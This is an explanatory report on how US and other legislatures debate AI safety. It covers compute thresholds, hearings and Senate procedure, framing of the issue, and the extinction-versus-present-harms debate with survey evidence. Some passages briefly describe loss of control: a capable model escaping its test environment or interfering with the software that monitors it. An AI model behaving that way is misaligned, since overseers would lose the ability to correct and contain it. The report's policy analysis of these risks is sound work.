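# AI Safety in National Policy Debates: Hearings, Forums and the Contested Policy Options

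## What the debate is about and how legislatures conduct it

Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators in many countries have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous and what the state should do about it. The factual disputes include what the newest systems can do and how they fail. Possible remedies include asking companies for promises, making them publish their safety practices, making them pay for harm, requiring permission before a release, and limiting the speed of development. The US Congress has enacted none of the binding remedies for the most capable systems. In 2025 it passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, against publishing intimate images (including AI-generated ones) without the subject's consent. California and New York, unlike Congress, have put duties on the leading developers.

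### Frontier models and the dangers people see in them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out a long task on a computer, so nobody can list all its uses when it goes on sale. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. A model that led the field in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026, so legislators need a more precise definition than "the most capable models" when they write a statute.

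Policymakers usually decide which models a rule covers by setting a compute threshold. The rule applies to models whose training takes more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of the operations in the main stage of training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 and triggers the reporting requirement.

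A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is the threshold's great convenience. But computation is only an input, and better methods get more capability out of the same amount of it. Some later texts therefore use other tests. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" on the basis of a classified assessment of what they can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, varies its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). (One oddity of vocabulary: since late September 2026 another Trump order has required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI". Recent official documents use the new term for the same technology.)

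The fears fall into roughly three groups, which are misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone uses a model to break into a computer network or get help with a biological weapon. Accidents happen without bad intent, as when a hospital relies on a model that gets a dose wrong. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct them. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, warned the Senate about a version of this in September 2026. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems, could in the worst case put a model beyond effective human control, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

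Developers voice these fears too. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics think the companies understate the danger, while others think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

Lawmakers are poorly equipped to judge between competing positions on AI safety without help. AI companies hold much of the evidence, including internal test results, records of failures, and unreleased models. Congress used to have its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. Members and their staff therefore rely on outsiders, most of whom have a stake in the outcome.

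### The main participants

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, hold most of the technical evidence and would bear most of the new duties, and they disagree about how many to accept. Smaller developers and those who publish open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) worry about rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or that hold them responsible for what others do with their models. Safety researchers at universities, non-profits and the companies themselves test models for dangerous behaviour, and many want binding rules. Civil rights and consumer groups tend to focus first on present harms such as biased hiring software, fraud, and chatbots that hurt children. National security officials are concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and competition with China, and they want early access to new models. State legislators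 have written most of the existing American law on the subject, and most do not want Congress to override it.

### Where the debate takes place

The most visible venue is the committee hearing. Invited witnesses give short oral remarks and submit a longer written version, then members take turns questioning them, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Some committees put witnesses under oath, though lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, largely decides which bills and issues get a hearing. Hearings also serve as publicity, and a bill can advance without one.

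Committees investigate as well as legislate. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote that subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely.

In a closed forum, legislators meet executives, researchers and advocates without cameras or an oath. People may speak more frankly there, but outsiders cannot check what anyone told the lawmakers. The Senate's AI Insight Forums of autumn 2023 worked this way.

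Anyone can respond to a public consultation. Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, began one in July 2026, though she is not obliged to act on the replies. She asked how financial firms use AI and where federal law has gaps, including on liability for AI errors that affect consumers, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

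Governments can also act without a vote in the legislature, for example by accepting voluntary commitments from companies. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. Seven companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment, and perhaps a consumer-protection case if the promise misled its customers.

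An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can immediately change what they test, buy and enforce. It cannot put new duties on private companies unless the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. Under Trump's own Order 14409, developers may choose to give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to thirty days before a wider release. In August 2026, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking what standards it uses to judge a model's national security risk, because they found those standards opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

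A bill takes longer than any of these. But if it passes, it binds companies whether or not they agree, and it stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office.

### How a US bill becomes law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Sponsors of a complicated bill often publish a discussion draft first and invite objections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew criticism from civil society, AI safety advocates and labour groups, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors.

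A new bill normally goes to the committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and most bills get no further. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on changes, and then votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

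Committee approval puts a bill on a calendar, which only lists what the chamber may consider. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. Party leaders largely decide which bills get a vote, so Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had a bipartisan AI bill, spent part of that month pressing congressional leaders for one, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

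In the House, a determined majority can move quickly. Most bills go through under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. For most other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of 13 seats, sets the terms of debate for each bill, and a simple majority can pass it.

Passing a bill is much harder in the Senate. The Senate must first agree to take up the bill, and senators can debate both that question and the bill itself without limit. To end debate, at least 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, the Senate must wait two days of session, and three-fifths of its members (usually 60 of 100) must vote for the motion. A bill with 55 supporters can therefore fail without getting a final vote.

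Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a veto. Overrides are rare, so sponsors usually have to consider the president's views while drafting.

Legislators can get around some of this by putting an AI provision inside a bill that leaders already intend to pass. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The bill moved under a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but lets senators challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. In the Congressional Record (2025) for 3 June, one senator gave notice that he would raise a point of order, a formal challenge under the rules, if the ban stayed in. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

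A bill must also become law within the two-year Congress in which its sponsor introduced it. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the federal AI bills of December 2026 will almost certainly lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so committees will have new chairs, but the same president will hold the veto.

In other legislatures, bills face obstacles at different stages. A British government with a secure majority can normally pass the bills it wants, so the main question is whether ministers will introduce one. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on it.

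### How one senator can stop a request

The Senate could not function if every item took days of debate and 60 votes, so it does most of its work by unanimous consent. A senator asks for something, and if nobody objects, the Senate has agreed to it. Many requests are trivial. Moments after that June 2025 speech on state AI laws, Senator John Hickenlooper asked to stop a roll call, and the presiding officer replied, "Without objection, it is so ordered."

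Unanimous consent can also bring a bill to the floor, or pass it without debate, even if no committee has considered it. The Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017) explains that a single objection defeats the request. The majority leader therefore checks with interested senators beforehand. If a senator gives notice of an objection, known as a "hold", the leader will often not make the request. The Senate's glossary entry for *unanimous consent* distinguishes routine requests, which senators grant freely, from those that affect the schedule or other senators' rights, which normally need clearance first.

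Republican senators objected to two AI bills in September 2026. On the 16th, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave it to the companies to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. On the 29th, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican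 objection*).

Press accounts of these episodes can mislead. The Express Tribune's headline said the Senate had blocked Kennedy's bill, and Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, said Paul had killed it. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported or opposed the bill. The bill also survived, and Kennedy could ask again, a committee could take up the text, or the majority leader could move to proceed to it and seek 60 votes. But few sponsors get that much floor time, and late in a Congress a single objection is close to a veto.

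### Timeline

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **16 May 2023:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **13 September 2023:** The Senate holds its first AI Insight Forum.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** Britain opens the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
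- **1 August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's frontier-model safety bill, SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers.
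- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws.
- **19 December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national AI law.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models before release.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act.
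- **9 September 2026:** Newsom signs two California bills on independent audits of AI systems.
- **16 September 2026:** Paul objects to Kennedy's "kill switch" bill.
- **29 September 2026:** Cruz objects to Warner's AI safety bill.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections.
- **Early December 2026:** Three federal proposals are before Congress: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

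## The competing meanings of safety

Nearly everyone in the American debate favours safe AI, so that position alone gives a legislator little guidance. "Safety" has a fairly settled meaning in older branches of engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe it as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, usually to protect human lives. Engineers also need a threshold of risk above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Governments have not agreed on a comparable number for AI. Without one, people tend to use "safety" to mean protection against whichever danger worries them most.

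### What a frame is

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in 1993. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a recommended remedy. A senator's speech on chatbots might do all four by saying that teenagers are confiding in software that encourages them to hurt themselves (the problem), that companies designed it to hold their attention (the cause), that nobody should profit from that (the judgement), and that Congress should therefore ban AI companions for minors, as the GUARD Act would (the remedy). Other speakers do only one or two of these things and let the audience infer the rest.

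That speech could be entirely true and still leave out the lonely teenager whom a chatbot helped, so two senators can agree on all the facts and still want different laws. A frame also affects who gets heard. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2024) points out that framing can change who seems to have a stake in an issue, or relevant expertise. (He is not the Senator Schiff who sponsors the MONITOR Act.) A committee that thinks of AI as a danger to children will want to hear from parents and psychiatrists, while one that thinks of it as a weapon will call intelligence officials and may hold the hearing in private.

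### Five frames

Most of what American legislators hear about AI safety fits one of five frames, or a mixture of them.

| Frame | Who uses it most | Typical sentence | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk and loss of control | Many safety researchers, some heads of frontier developers, a few legislators in each party | Nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. | Testing before release, licensing, a power to halt or slow development |
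| Present harms | Civil rights, consumer and parents' groups, many state legislators | AI is already hurting people, and the companies should answer for it. | Liability, rules against discrimination, bans on particular uses |
| National security | Defence and intelligence officials, and the committees that oversee them | The government needs to know what a model can do before an enemy uses it. | Early government access, classified tests, tighter security at developers |
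| Economic opportunity | Much of the industry, free-market think tanks, the Trump administration | Heavy rules would cost the country jobs, cures and growth. | Voluntary standards, few new duties, one national rulebook |
| National competition | Members of both parties, the White House, some developers | If America does not lead in AI, China will. | Export controls on chips, faster building of data centres, no unilateral slowdown |

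National security and national competition are easy to confuse. A security official worries about an attack on the power grid no matter who has the best models. Someone focused on competition worries about relative position, and may accept more danger at home to keep the lead. A later section covers the argument that a slowdown would give that lead to China. The present-harms frame is not limited to one party; Senator Hawley, who sponsors the GUARD Act, is a Republican.

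Politicians freely mix different frames. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with Trump's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In the next paragraph, he acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security problems and that agencies must handle them together.

The popularity of each frame also changes over time. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute who had testified at three AI hearings, compares two Senate hearings. In May 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee discussed licensing, audits and a new federal regulator. In May 2025, the Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at both, asking for regulation at the first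 and calling requirements for prior approval "disastrous" at the second.

The analyst's description of the earlier debate as "fear-based" is itself a framing. The comparison also overstates how far individual senators had changed their minds, because it involves two different committees with chairs from different parties. But Altman's position clearly changed, as did the White House's after Trump replaced Biden.

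### One model, five remedies

Some AI models can read a program's code and find mistakes an intruder could use. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a one-page summary of Order 14409, describes models that can find previously unknown flaws, write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. The software's owner can use the same discovery to write a patch. What should the government do about such models?

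Someone worried about loss of control will notice that a system able to break into computers might also break out of its test environment or interfere with the software that monitors it. On this view, the cause is that developers build abilities they cannot reliably contain, so it seems natural to require proof of containment before release, and perhaps before further training.

A consumer advocate will think of a clinic whose patient records end up for sale, and of the patients who then get calls from fraudsters. The advocate would argue that the company that earned money from the AI model should pay for the damage to others, or at least have a legal duty to take care.

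For a security official, safety means protecting power stations, banks and military networks from foreign intelligence services. The official wants access to the model before anyone else, time to patch the most important systems, and secrecy about the test results.

An advocate of economic opportunity sees the tool as a product. Flawed software costs businesses a great deal, skilled testers are scarce, and the tool is a cheap substitute for them. In this view, the problem is delay caused by regulators, and the obvious course is to get the tool to every software company quickly and leave the terms to voluntary standards.

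Finally, people who think in terms of national competition will ask whether China has an equally good model. If China will soon have one, they will argue that American defenders need theirs now and that the government should restrict the chips Chinese developers need to catch up.

These remedies interfere with each other. Secret testing keeps results from the patients' lawyers. A quick release to every software company also reaches some criminals. Order 14409 mostly follows the national security frame, in a form the industry could accept. Its voluntary early access covers the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure, with a period of 30 days rather than the 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The shorter period delays developers less but gives defenders less time. The order also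 sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, as ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether defenders can patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them once a model is widely available. Advocates of quick release tend to assume that defenders will be faster, while advocates of restriction tend to assume that attackers will be. This is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a large bank and a small clinic.

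### The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

In June 2023, a month after the heads of the leading developers signed their statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords later took a milder version of this view. It held that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

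1. Legislators, journalists and the public have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a substantial share of it.
3. Without that talk, much of this attention would go to present harms such as bias, fraud and fake pornography.
4. Attention to present harms does more good, because those harms are certain and people know how to reduce them.
5. So people should talk less about extinction.

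Critics often also question the motives behind warnings about AI. *Nature* suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. If it does, that is a reason to distrust certain speakers, but it does not make the danger any smaller. Many who signed the extinction statement were scientists with no AI company to promote.

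Attention is clearly limited, but the weakest step in the distraction argument is probably the claim that extinction talk draws attention away from present harms in particular. A headline about extinction might attract readers who would otherwise have ignored AI, and who then also learn about fraud. Some remedies, including independent testing and incident reporting, address both concerns. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues for presuming that claims of distraction are false. That presumption seems too hasty for Congress, where few bills reach the floor and one can take another's place.

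In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects to the idea that present harms deserve priority because they are certain. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. His benchmark is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He thinks a risk to the whole species should be lower still. In one survey, however, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 percent, which is half a million times the aviation figure.

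The 5 percent figure is an expert guess, and no one has a good way to check it. Even so, Price's argument refutes the claim that legislators may ignore the risk of extinction because it is speculative. The argument does not show how they should divide a year's hearings between extinction and fraud, and Price recommends working on both.

### What survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

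One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be. (Only the June experiment included all three ratings.)

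The extinction headlines did affect their readers. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If such headlines also distract people, their readers should have rated immediate harms lower. These are the estimated effects on those ratings, in points:

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
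|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates go against the distraction argument, but most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted for the number of tests because some would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in February is clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it just misses the usual 5 percent cut-off (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not reappear in June, with more American participants. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

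A large distraction effect on public opinion looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments cannot settle whether talk of extinction displaces other subjects in a legislature. Committee chairs have limited hearing time and must choose among subjects, unlike survey participants, who can give every danger the highest rating. Senators also hear from the same lobbyists and constituents for years, whereas the participants read five headlines once. To answer the question for Congress, researchers have to look at how members allocate hearing days, staff time and floor votes, or at whom they listen to, as Leach did in a study of Senate testimony.

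The federal record doesn't fit a strong version of the distraction argument very well. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with a present harm, while no bill on catastrophic risk has become law. However, nobody knows what Congress would have done about biased hiring software without the extinction debate.

Warnings of extinction might also persuade few people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the message was about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. It argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. A campaigner who accepts this could lead with jobs while still believing that extinction is the greatest danger.

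Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that talk of existential risk and an arms race with China has let AI companies and "AI safety" organisations decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision they believe belongs to elected governments. They say these groups have also taken over terms such as "safety case" (in engineering, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use) and given them looser meanings. As a result, they argue, armed forces may adopt AI systems that would fail the older standards.

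They are right that companies have mostly chosen their own thresholds. But they group people who fear extinction with people who talk of an arms race, and the two often oppose each other. Many who fear extinction want governments to set binding limits and slow development down, whereas those who talk of an arms race usually want it to speed up.

### Whether the public influences what legislators say

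Schiff's study measures legislators' own attention more directly. He collected 4.9 million public messages from Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, from January 2017 to December 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to detect three frames. The innovation frame covers growth and productivity, the competition frame covers rivalry with other countries, mainly China, and the ethics frame covers bias, inequality, rights, accountability and safety. One message could count towards several frames.

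In those three years, the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of what members of Congress wrote on AI, and the competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter. In the public messages, the ethics frame rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so Congress's growing interest in AI ethics evidently did not come from a large rise in concern among people tweeting about AI.

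Schiff next checked whether weeks with more public messages were also weeks with more congressional ones. In a week when public messages were one standard deviation above normal, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22.4 percent. Messages in the innovation frame increased by 20.2 percent. The increases of 13.1 percent for ethics and 3.7 percent for competition were not statistically significant. Congressional messages had little effect on public ones, at 2.4 percent. A further analysis of whether public messages predicted congressional ones in the following weeks gave similar results.

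Schiff concludes that the public draws Congress's attention to AI only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. The finding about ethics is weak, because an increase of 13.1 percent is not trivial and, with about two congressional ethics messages a week, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Schiff also warns that the results do not prove causation, since a news event could have prompted both the public and Congress to discuss AI in the same week.

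The study has other limits for the present debate. People who post with the hashtag #AI do not represent the public well, and many of them probably work in technology. A senator's post takes little effort and is weak evidence of how the senator will vote. The ethics frame combines concerns that the distraction argument treats as competing, so the study cannot show whether Congress was hearing about biased software or machines escaping human control. The data end almost three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame has since become popular.

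### Renaming as framing

Governments also frame AI through the names they give institutions. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry. The institute continued to test frontier models and fund research on loss of control. The change therefore narrowed its work on present harms mostly to crimes, while its work on catastrophic risk stayed largely the same.

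In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute, however, had never had the power to limit anyone.

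Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and still tested models and wrote guidance. Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission continued under a new name. But Lutnick changed the priorities. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. He also told it to oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already measure, and makes it harder to justify work on loss of control in future systems.

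Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", has changed less, leaving statutes, existing regulations and contracts as they were. Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before signing, he asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". According to Jennifer Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition for Congress, and until Congress adopts one, "super intelligence" covers whatever federal law already defines as AI.

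That definition of "super intelligence" covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which, read literally, includes spam filters. AI researchers, however, normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, which is what people worried about loss of control fear most. Trump chose the word to advertise opportunity, but it may remind people of the danger instead. In early December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

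The new vocabulary also makes bills harder to draft. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but not simpler AI such as spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will reserve the new term for models at or near the level of superintelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's order, though Giella found both terms on several departments' websites.

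By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The changes to its management in 2026 matter much more than its latest name. Its director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By November a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The end of publication is probably the most serious of these changes for members of Congress,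 who have no technical office of their own, because it removes one of the few sources of test results that did not come from the companies.

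## How safety reached the legislative agenda, in 2023 and again in 2026

Congress paid little attention to the dangers of advanced AI before 2023, a good deal that year, less in 2025, and more than ever from July 2026. AI systems became more capable throughout, so capability alone can't explain the pattern. Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for the process by which some problems get lawmakers' attention and others do not. The best-known account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in federal health and transport policy over several years and published his theory in 1984.

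### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon described three "streams" of activity in lawmaking that run at the same time and largely independently of each other. He thought laws rarely came about in a sequence where officials notice a problem, experts work out a solution, and legislators vote on it.

In the problem stream, people try to persuade officials that some bad condition is a problem the government should solve. They may point to a statistic such as road deaths, the failure of an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is something sudden and visible, typically a plane crash or the like, that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters and oil spills, later added that a focusing event does harm or plainly could, and that officials and the public learn of it at about the same time.

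In the policy stream, specialists in universities, agencies, think tanks and congressional offices draft proposals and criticise each other's. The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must approve them. This process can take years, so a solution often exists before the problem that somebody eventually attaches it to.

The politics stream consists of the national mood, the activity of interest groups, and who holds office. An election can change it overnight.

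A policy window is a short period in which action is possible. For a law to result, roughly the following has to happen:

1. An event makes a problem urgent, or an election changes who is in charge.
2. Someone who has invested time and reputation in a proposal (a "policy entrepreneur") presents it as the answer.
3. Enough people in power see an advantage in supporting it.
4. They act before attention moves elsewhere.

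If any of these steps fails, officials may keep discussing the subject without deciding anything. Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying attention to, from the decision agenda, the much shorter list of subjects they are about to act on.

Before ChatGPT, AI safety was barely on the legislative agenda. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's theory to 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but the events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly about economic gains and foreign rivals. General statements about ethics frequently led to no specific proposal. Schiff suggests that officials found it easier to act on concerns that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, than on concerns such as inequality.

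### The first window: 2023

ChatGPT let legislators try the technology for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. AI researchers and company heads signed it. Critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that the concrete harms of existing systems deserved attention instead (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

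Few legislators wanted the specific remedy that the March letter proposed. The May statement proposed no remedy, so the heads of rival companies could sign it alongside their academic critics. The range of signatories made the statement newsworthy, but without a proposal Congress had nothing to vote on. Neither document was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because both were expert warnings about the future, with no victims or damage.

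So much attention produced no federal statute partly because the policy stream wasn't ready. Legislators were discussing licences, audits and a new agency, but had no settled text and no agreed way to define the models a law should cover. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in that Congress, but it went no further.

Political conditions also made legislation difficult in 2023. Republicans controlled the House while Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and in October the House spent three weeks without a Speaker. Senate leaders chose to hold forums before drafting bills. Meanwhile, President Biden acted without Congress, securing voluntary commitments from the companies in July and issuing an executive order in October. This probably took some pressure off legislators, who could tell constituents that the government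 was already acting.

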